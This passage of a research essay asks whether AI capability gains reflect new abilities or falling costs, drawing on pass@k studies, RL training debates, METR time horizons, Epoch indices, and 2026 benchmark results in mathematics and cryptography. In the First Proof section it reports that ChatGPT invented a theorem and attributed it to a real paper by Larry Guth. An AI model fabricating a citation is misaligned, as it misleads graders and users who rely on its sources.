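| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

The first row is good evidence for the cost-reduction reading. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite problems in one attempt. A weaker model solved more by trying each problem 250 times.

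Repeated attempts were sometimes cheaper as well. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost 3.6 cents per problem and solved 29.6% of the problems, while one attempt with GPT-4o cost 13 cents and solved 24%. Each solved problem therefore cost about 12 cents with DeepSeek and 54 cents with GPT-4o. But the savings disappear with many more attempts. At the same price per attempt, going from five attempts to 250 would raise the DeepSeek bill for the 300 problems from about $11 to $540 and solve about 79 more, at nearly $7 per additional solution.

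Brown and colleagues found that the gains often followed a simple curve:

ln(pass@k) ≈ a · k^b

a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task, so the score rises towards 100% more and more slowly. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so using a better model had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, much as a price cut would allow. The fit was poor in some cases, including one model's attempts at computer-checked proofs. The curve also implies that every model will solve every problem given enough attempts, so it can't describe the eight Pythia models that never solved a CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues guess that these models had seen too little code in training.

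An average success rate can hide problems that a model has almost no chance of solving. Gemma-2B's success rate of 0.02% works out to an average of two successes per problem in 10,000 attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 86% of them at least once. It solved 7.1%, so nearly all its successes came from a few problems. Dividing the price of an attempt by a benchmark's average success rate can therefore greatly underestimate the cost of solving a typical unsolved problem.

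### Does training add abilities or make them cheaper?

Many recent gains in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Researchers can compare the base model, before this training, with the trained one on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If the base model catches up when k is large, training has mostly reduced the number of attempts needed to use an existing ability.

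*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that trained models did better than their base models with few attempts, but that the base models matched or overtook them with many. The comparisons used values of k, the number of attempts per problem, from 128 to 1,024, according to *Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?* The base models overtook the trained ones because training also narrows the range of approaches a model uses, so it may stop trying the unusual one that a particular problem needs.

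*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect little more from the standard method. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to reinforce, so the method teaches the model nothing directly about the problems just beyond its reach.

Two later experiments found much the same as Yue and colleagues on a small scale:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. On these problems, training saved the buyer at least four attempts on average.
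- *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model. Training raised its score by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64. The report calls the answer "decisive", which is too strong. These two scores are what 20 and 19 problems out of 30 would give, so the whole drop could be a single problem.

Other researchers claim that long training extends what a model can solve at all. *CoScale-RL* (2026) attributes this view to supporters of ProRL, a method that trains for much longer than usual. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives the claim some support. It found that another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 40.8%, even when formatting errors were not penalized.

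*KARL* (2026) makes a stronger claim for agents that do knowledge work. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. The paper concludes that training taught the agent things the base model had not learned. But the result would be the same if training had only cut the number of attempts needed for success by a factor of about eight, and the comparison stopped at sixteen attempts. A higher average score also doesn't show that the base model would fail on any particular problem if it had more attempts.

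*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) formally defines expanded capability and improved efficiency. Training expands capability if the trained agent solves at least one problem that the base agent cannot solve with any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if both can solve a problem and the trained agent does so more reliably. These definitions closely match the breakthrough and cost-reduction readings. Taken literally, though, the first almost never applies to a language model, because the model has some tiny chance of producing any answer. Like the breakthrough reading, it needs a limit on spending to be useful.

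The budgets in these experiments are very small. At one cent an attempt, 1,024 attempts cost about $10. A base model that succeeds within that budget already had the ability, but one that fails might still have succeeded with $1,000 or $1 million.

Small changes to a model can also make an ability much cheaper to use. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) points out that base models already backtrack and check their work, and attributes the gain from training to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If a problem needs three such decisions and the base model makes each one 1% of the time, it makes all three once in a million attempts. Training that makes all three routine cuts the cost of solving the problem by a factor of about a million.

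Several rounds of training could lower it much further. Training on problems that a model sometimes solves may raise its chance of solving harder ones from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The model can then learn from its successes on the harder problems, and the process can start again. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes ordering problems by difficulty, which is one way to try this. Each round would reduce the cost, but together the rounds could produce an ability that nobody could have afforded to get from the original model.

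*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already do, but may bring out new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the base model's ability. The survey also cites evidence that distillation from a stronger model improves pass@k. For the small model this is a new ability, but the stronger model already had it and usually cost more to run, so distillation fits the pattern of an ability appearing first in an expensive form.

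### Lucky guesses and faulty checkers

A high pass@k can partly reflect guessing. Every answer in the AIME contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a test with four answer choices, 64 guesses would almost certainly include it. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that training makes correct reasoning more likely and reduces spurious guesses, so a base model may catch up on final answers but not on reasoning.

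Not all correct answers are guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school arithmetic problems and judged more than 90% of it valid. Fifteen of these answers came from the hardest problems, which the model solved at most 10% of the time. Of those, eleven had valid reasoning, one did not, and three matched an official answer that was itself wrong. The larger of their two Llama models never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so pass@k counted the problem as solved by the weaker model and failed by the stronger one.

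Programs that check software are sometimes wrong too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution, so a wrong solution might pass if the model tried often enough. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct.

A checker's error rate matters more as success becomes rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and its checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. A million attempts will produce about one correct answer and 1,000 accepted wrong ones. Someone who pays for all those attempts still can't tell which accepted answer is correct. To be useful here, the checker must wrongly accept fewer than about one bad answer in a million.

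Without a checker, extra attempts soon stop helping. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a Llama model from 100 to 10,000, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick the correct answers without looking at the solutions, either by choosing the most common answer, which cannot work when the correct one is rare, or by using a second model to score each attempt. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

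People can check some of the work that programs can't, but checking it may cost far more than producing it. If each attempt costs one cent and one in 10,000 succeeds, finding a solution costs $100 on average when a program can check the attempts for free. If an expert has to check each attempt at a cost of $100, it costs about $1 million.

### When money can replace ability

Money substitutes best for ability when someone can check partial progress. The model that gets each of ten decisive steps right one time in 32 needs about 10^15 attempts if it must complete all ten before anyone checks the result. It needs about 320 attempts at single steps if a checker can confirm each one before the model goes on to the next. Lean can confirm that a step in a proof is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. A mathematician who supplies a good plan can therefore help more than a large increase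 in the number of attempts.

Running a model repeatedly achieves little if it chooses the same unsuitable method every time. Giving it different instructions, or letting it learn from earlier failures, can help if it has some chance of reaching the right method. If the chance is one in 10^15, paying for more of the same attempts is hopeless, and the money is better spent on training or on people who have the missing idea.

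Some tasks need facts that no amount of thinking can supply. A model can propose 10,000 drugs in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test them, and a trial may have to follow patients for five years. A larger budget can pay for more trials at once, but it can't shorten that wait.

Most of these obstacles do not arise in mathematics, because a proof usually needs no new measurements and a computer can check it reliably. The main unknown is the chance that an attempt will succeed, which a buyer can rarely estimate before the first solution appears.

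## How to tell a jump from a steady trend

Buyers can rarely estimate the price of an unsolved problem, but they can compare a new result with the scores of earlier models. Four patterns in these scores can feel sudden to someone who notices only the newest score. The scores in this table are invented, and the earlier trend is always 10 points a year.

| Pattern | Scores in four successive years | How to recognise it |
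|---|---|---|
| A jump above the trend | 100, 110, 135, 145 | One large step, then the old rate again |
| A lasting change of slope | 100, 110, 130, 150 | Every later step is larger |
| A steady trend crossing a threshold | 100, 110, 120, 130 | No unusual step, but a task people care about needs 115 |
| A change in what is measured | 100, 110, 125, 135 | The second year's model scores 115 on the new test |

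Of the four patterns, a jump is the best evidence for the breakthrough reading, though a company can also cause one by suddenly spending much more. A change of slope fits both readings, because prices may be falling faster, budgets may be growing, or new abilities may be arriving more often. A steady trend that crosses a threshold fits the cost-reduction reading. A change of measurement supports neither reading, because it doesn't make the models any better.

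The first two patterns look alike in the third year, because both scores are above the trend. Only later models show whether progress has returned to its old rate. A change of measurement is easier to rule out, because an evaluator can run an old model on the new test.

### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. For a trend that rises in a straight line,

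size in years = (new value − value the trend predicts for that date) / yearly progress

The jump in the table's first row equals (135 − 120) / 10, or a year and a half, of earlier progress. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it equals 100 or more. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier record was clear enough to make the departure from the trend unmistakable.

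Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events across 37 technological trends were large, robust jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons and the steamship *Great Eastern*. Five more events were moderate, robust jumps. These figures overstate how common large jumps are, because the investigators began with about 90 suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous (AI Impacts, 2019), so they were looking where people already suspected a jump.

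Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what is measured. Yudkowsky has remarked that the atomic bomb might look ordinary on a graph of destruction per dollar. Similarly, if the best AI system's performance jumps while performance per dollar stays on trend, the jump probably came only from higher spending.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, with the scores rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

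Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. At 14 points a year, that gain equals a little over four months of progress.

However, some of those months had already passed. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra eight to ten weeks earlier, in the first half of September, and the trend alone would have added two points or slightly more in that time. That leaves two to three points, or two to two and a half months of progress, as a possible jump.

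Fable 5.2's lead is larger when measured against a forecast made beforehand. On September 1, Epoch AI extended its trend line to the end of the year, with a range meant to contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. For November 9, the line is at about 168 and the top of the range is just under 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the line and right at the top edge of the range.

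Epoch AI also revises its scores. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a list of one researcher's findings, shows GPT-6 Astra at 166 in mid-September, three points lower than in November. If the same revision raised Fable 5.2's score by three points, it would have scored 171 on the September version, well inside the range. The revision alone equals two and a half months of progress, though the model did not change. Any recent model's score is also uncertain by about three points either way.

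All of these figures are tiny by the standards of AI Impacts. A moderate discontinuity would need a jump of 140 points, but only 78 points separate Fable 5.2 from LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023. The categories suit technologies that improve slowly. In a field this fast, a jump far too small to count as a discontinuity can still upset people's plans for the next few months.

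### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI also looked for a lasting change of slope in data from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the 17 models that had set a record on release, trying 5,000 possible breakpoint dates. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit is not enough to show a break. Epoch AI compared the models on two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Two lines scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, while one line scored 48.8 and 50.4. These scores favour a break by about 13 to one on AIC and about six to one on BIC. Epoch AI then drew 2,000 new samples from the same data. Two lines scored better than one in 90% of the samples on AIC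 and in about 80% on BIC.

The date of the break is much less certain than the speed-up. The 90% range runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the slope may have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. This test also left out smoothly accelerating curves, which have no break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four records of AI ability and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of the records, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Some smooth curves also predicted well. The fourth record showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model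 gets five attempts and no outside tools.

On September 12, 2024, Epoch AI's published trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. The difference gives an estimated jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The ranges around the two lines overlap, so the real jump could have been much smaller.

This record therefore seems to contain both a jump and a change of slope, but it can't show whether they reflect new abilities or falling costs. Reasoning models were trained differently and also used far more inference compute, and the index doesn't account for the cost per task. An older model given as much compute for repeated attempts might have closed part of the gap.

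The same question has come up about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit them quite well.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

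In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether sudden gains between smaller and larger models, rather than between earlier and later ones, were real or came from the way tests were scored. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

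In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring rules caused most of these jumps. Many tests give no credit for a nearly right answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

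When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. Wei replied in a blog post that a nearly correct sum is no use to someone who wants the right answer.

These positions are compatible, because steady progress on individual digits can take a model across a threshold that matters to its users. A model that scores 3% can also produce a solution at a finite price if a checker can recognise a correct answer, because it will succeed about once in 32 independent attempts.

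Later researchers tried to predict the thresholds. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues gave small models so many attempts that they could measure success rates which ordinary tests record as zero. Those rates improved smoothly, and the researchers used them to predict, before training a larger model, how well it would write code. This directly supports the falling-costs explanation, since the small models could already do the tasks but needed many attempts for each success.

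In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task itself, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. In some cases they could predict the threshold for the ability in models that used up to four times as much training compute. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that is about a year's warning.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that models stayed at chance level on some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point. This held even with a smoother measure of success, so the scoring rule explains many sudden gains but probably not all of them.

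### Percentages and log-odds

Even without an all-or-nothing scoring rule, percentages can hide a steady trend. A common remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

The first two steps are about equal, which Todd realised too late in his own forecasts. A forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and then expects one from 10% to 12% is predicting, probably unintentionally, that progress will slow by about 70%.

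The scale comes from the equation that Ho and colleagues use to relate a model's ability C to its score on a benchmark of difficulty D. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α · (C − D)

If ability rises steadily, so do the log-odds of the benchmark score, while the percentage follows an S-shaped curve. The slope α is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year. At that rate, the score takes two years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with an α of 4, and six months on one with an α of 16. The second benchmark would seem to show a sudden jump, although ability rose at the same speed in both cases.

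The size of a point on any capability scale depends on the assumptions behind the scale. The essay *General capability* (2026) compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a serious objection to any precise claim about slopes, including the doubling in 2024, because stretching one part of the scale can create or remove a speed-up. It matters less for claims about jumps, since a smooth rescaling cannot turn an abrupt step into a gradual one.

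### ARC-AGI-3

Some sudden gains still look unusual when measured in log-odds. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar games, and every leading AI model scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

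On ARC-AGI-3, going from 1% to 70.3% adds about 5.5 to the log-odds, and the real change was larger because the March scores were below 1%. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the best published score rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025 to 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, which adds 3.6. The log-odds therefore rose by about 0.5 a month on ARC-AGI-2 and at least 0.7 a month on ARC-AGI-3, so progress on the newer test was faster, but not many times faster.

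Most of the gain came by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If the September and November results are comparable, the log-odds rose by at least 5.1 in the about six months to September and by only 0.3 in the next two months.

It is hard to say how far above trend this was, because AI Impacts' formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, and nobody can calculate a rate from scores that are all close to zero. A model that would succeed once in 100 tries and one that would succeed once in 10,000 both score about 0% on a small test, even though they are 4.6 apart in log-odds. The March models may therefore have been close to succeeding on the test or far from it.

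The setup also affected scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points more than in the standard one. The March models might also have scored higher in a setup built for them.

The ECI gives a reason to doubt that a completely new ability appeared. Its best score rose by about 15 points between March and November, from GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6 to Fable 5.2's 174. That is about a year's normal progress in eight months. If a benchmark's scores climb steeply with ability, a gain of that size could raise them from almost nothing to 70%. Still, ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest case for a breakthrough among these benchmark results.

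### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon avoids the upper limit of a percentage by measuring success against the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent six independent runs at each task and fits a curve that we can write as

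chance of success = σ(β · ln(h / T))

where T is the time the task takes a person, σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At T = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of around that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help a buyer only with the mixed third, or with tasks the model can do but so rarely that it failed in all six runs.

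METR (2026) puts the doubling time of the horizon at about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a tripling each year. Growth was faster near the end of that period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, or 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold growth a year. He noted that progress had involved no very large jumps, despite several much bigger training runs. This looks like a change of slope. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and estimates an acceleration of 40%.

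The horizon and the ECI largely measure the same trend. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to a steady doubling of the horizon. The two should not count as independent evidence of acceleration.

Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

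This could easily create a false speed-up, but the timing doesn't match the speed-up in 2024. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the best models passed through the easy range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, and October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about 30 minutes. The horizon began to grow faster just as each doubling was getting harder. If Fithian's curve is right, the usual chart understates how much progress sped up.

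Measurements have become less precise as the horizon has grown. By May 2026, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only five of its 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Claude Opus 4.6's range of 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings, so a jump equal to a year of progress at the recent rate could go undetected.

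The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about human completion times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this possibility remains untested.

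### Benchmarks and real work

A smooth and accurate trend may still measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon implied by the models' ECI scores was 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, Naam's method implies a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October.

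Part of that gap comes from the conversion. METR had not measured any 80% horizon near 26.7 hours. Its figure for the Mythos preview in May was just over three hours, which would make the gap about 15-fold.

Horizons at 80% success are also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, such as a request with missing information. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are like this. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Among the best models in early 2026, the 50% horizon was roughly eight times as long as the 80% horizon. With that ratio, the 94% horizon on METR's curve is an eighth as long as the 80% horizon. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of the difference, although probably not all of it. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the internal figure down.

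Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So models with similar ECI scores can differ greatly in usefulness, and a jump in the index doesn't necessarily mean that models can do much more work.

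METR has drawn a similar conclusion about its own measurements. Its update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the title goes on to say that they "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR's researchers found none of the evaluations the models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

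The speed-up may be limited to work that a computer can check. The three records in which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted with reinforcement learning. For other work, the old trend and the new one may both be unreliable guides to when the solution price will reach the spending ceiling.

### A procedure

An evaluator who wants to classify a new result can work through four steps:

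1. **Fix the budget.** Run the new model and the best older one at the same total cost, then give the older one 10 and 100 times as much. If it catches up at 100 times the cost, the gain is a price cut of up to 100-fold. If more money barely helps, a new ability becomes more likely.
2. **Choose a scale before seeing the result.** Log-odds suit a single benchmark, provided the scores are not all close to zero. If the test or the setup has changed, rerun an old model to find out how many points the change is worth.
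3. **Test for a break.** Fit the trend without the new result. As later models arrive, compare a straight line with a one-off jump, a steeper slope and a smooth curve. One point above the line cannot distinguish between them.
4. **Compare the result with a forecast made beforehand.** A score inside the published range is no reason to abandon the old trend, however sudden it feels. A score far outside the range means that the forecaster's trend or budget was wrong, and the runs in the first step can help to show which.

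## The mathematics and cryptography results of 2026

This procedure is hard to apply to the most famous mathematical results of 2026, because the companies behind them published little about failed attempts, total spending or how older models would have done. First Proof, a non-profit run by mathematicians, and Epoch AI did collect such figures on less famous problems. Their tests show how much a reported cost can leave out.

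### Records from known methods

The RSA factoring records are the year's clearest examples of falling costs. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can factor a certain large number into its two primes. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest public test number anyone had factored had 829 bits. Eric Lu of the company Cognition then factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

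Anyone could have estimated the computing needed for these records years earlier. With the number field sieve, the fastest general method known for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, so someone with enough money could have done it in 2020. The agents mainly saved programmers' time and put spare machines to use. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with fleets of data-centre graphics processors could now break keys of that size.

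The record ranks of elliptic curves also came from an old method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that they used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This looks like a cost reduction too, but no formula predicts what the next record will cost. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, so a curve of rank 33 may not exist.

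Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic also spent $100,000 on tokens to search for weaknesses in cryptographic methods with its Mythos Preview model, and found some. Anthropic prompted the model for hard findings and ruled out "low hanging fruit". The sum gives a rough price for such findings in mid-2026, but it doesn't show what an earlier model would have found for $100,000, or for $10 million.

### First Proof

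First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so every problem has a proof that no model can look up. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten problems over five days around the end of May. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. At least two expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had produced it.

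One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. University teams built the other three, which were harnesses (programs that call a model many times and check its work). An answer counts as a pass in the table if the editors asked for minor revisions at most.

| System | Main model | Passes | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
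| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Technical faults hurt two of the teams. ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem because of errors on OpenAI's end, and timeouts corrupted some of Momus' runs.

Three of the systems relied mainly on the same model, so their results show the effect of extra spending. ChatGPT failed Problem 3, on probability, for $16 and Problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation, for $11. ProofCouncil passed both, for $712 and $313. Problem 5 had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and ProofCouncil's solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. This supports the cost-reduction reading, since a model that failed at a low cost could succeed at about 28 to 45 times that cost. But the UCLA team spent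 more than $600 on each problem and failed both, so success also depends on how a team spends the money.

ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4, in geometry, more than on any other problem, but made only partial progress. ChatGPT made up a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem. Guth had solved the problem in about two weeks, using a third of his working time.

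Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. The time people spend on a problem is therefore a poor guide to the cost of solving it with AI.

The third batch, in October, had ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 and a new version of ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. With a single prompt per problem, the cost per solution fell from $23 to about $5 in four months. The true fall may be larger or smaller, because the problems were different and their known proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight.

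The third batch also produced good evidence that spending more can't always make up for a less capable model. A team spent about $2,000 running a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, about 55 times what GPT-6 Astra's seven solutions cost, and every answer contained major errors. Reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. A better harness might have improved Kimi K3's results, but the ProofCouncil results suggest that a harness adds only one or two solutions to a model that can already find several.

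### Erdős problems, with the failures counted

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and one of the leaders of its First Proof team, has complained about how companies report results like these. "Successes are announced and failures are not," Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He also objected that companies often leave out their costs and the help mathematicians gave, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

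*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to answer most of these complaints. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and seemed especially interesting and difficult. A model had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean.

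GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. The other four models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With the failures included, each success cost about $10,000, so publishing only the successes would have understated the price by a factor of 44.

The evaluators didn't yet know GPT-6 Astra's prices and used a cheaper model's instead, which accidentally let it spend about $550 on each attempt rather than $300. With the larger budget, it solved one more problem, at a cost of $405, but the official score excludes that solution. Dividing the budget per attempt by the success rate gives about $10,200 per solution at $300 and about $12,500 at $550. In these few results, the larger budget produced more solutions but did not make each one cheaper.

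Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with various budgets and settings.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

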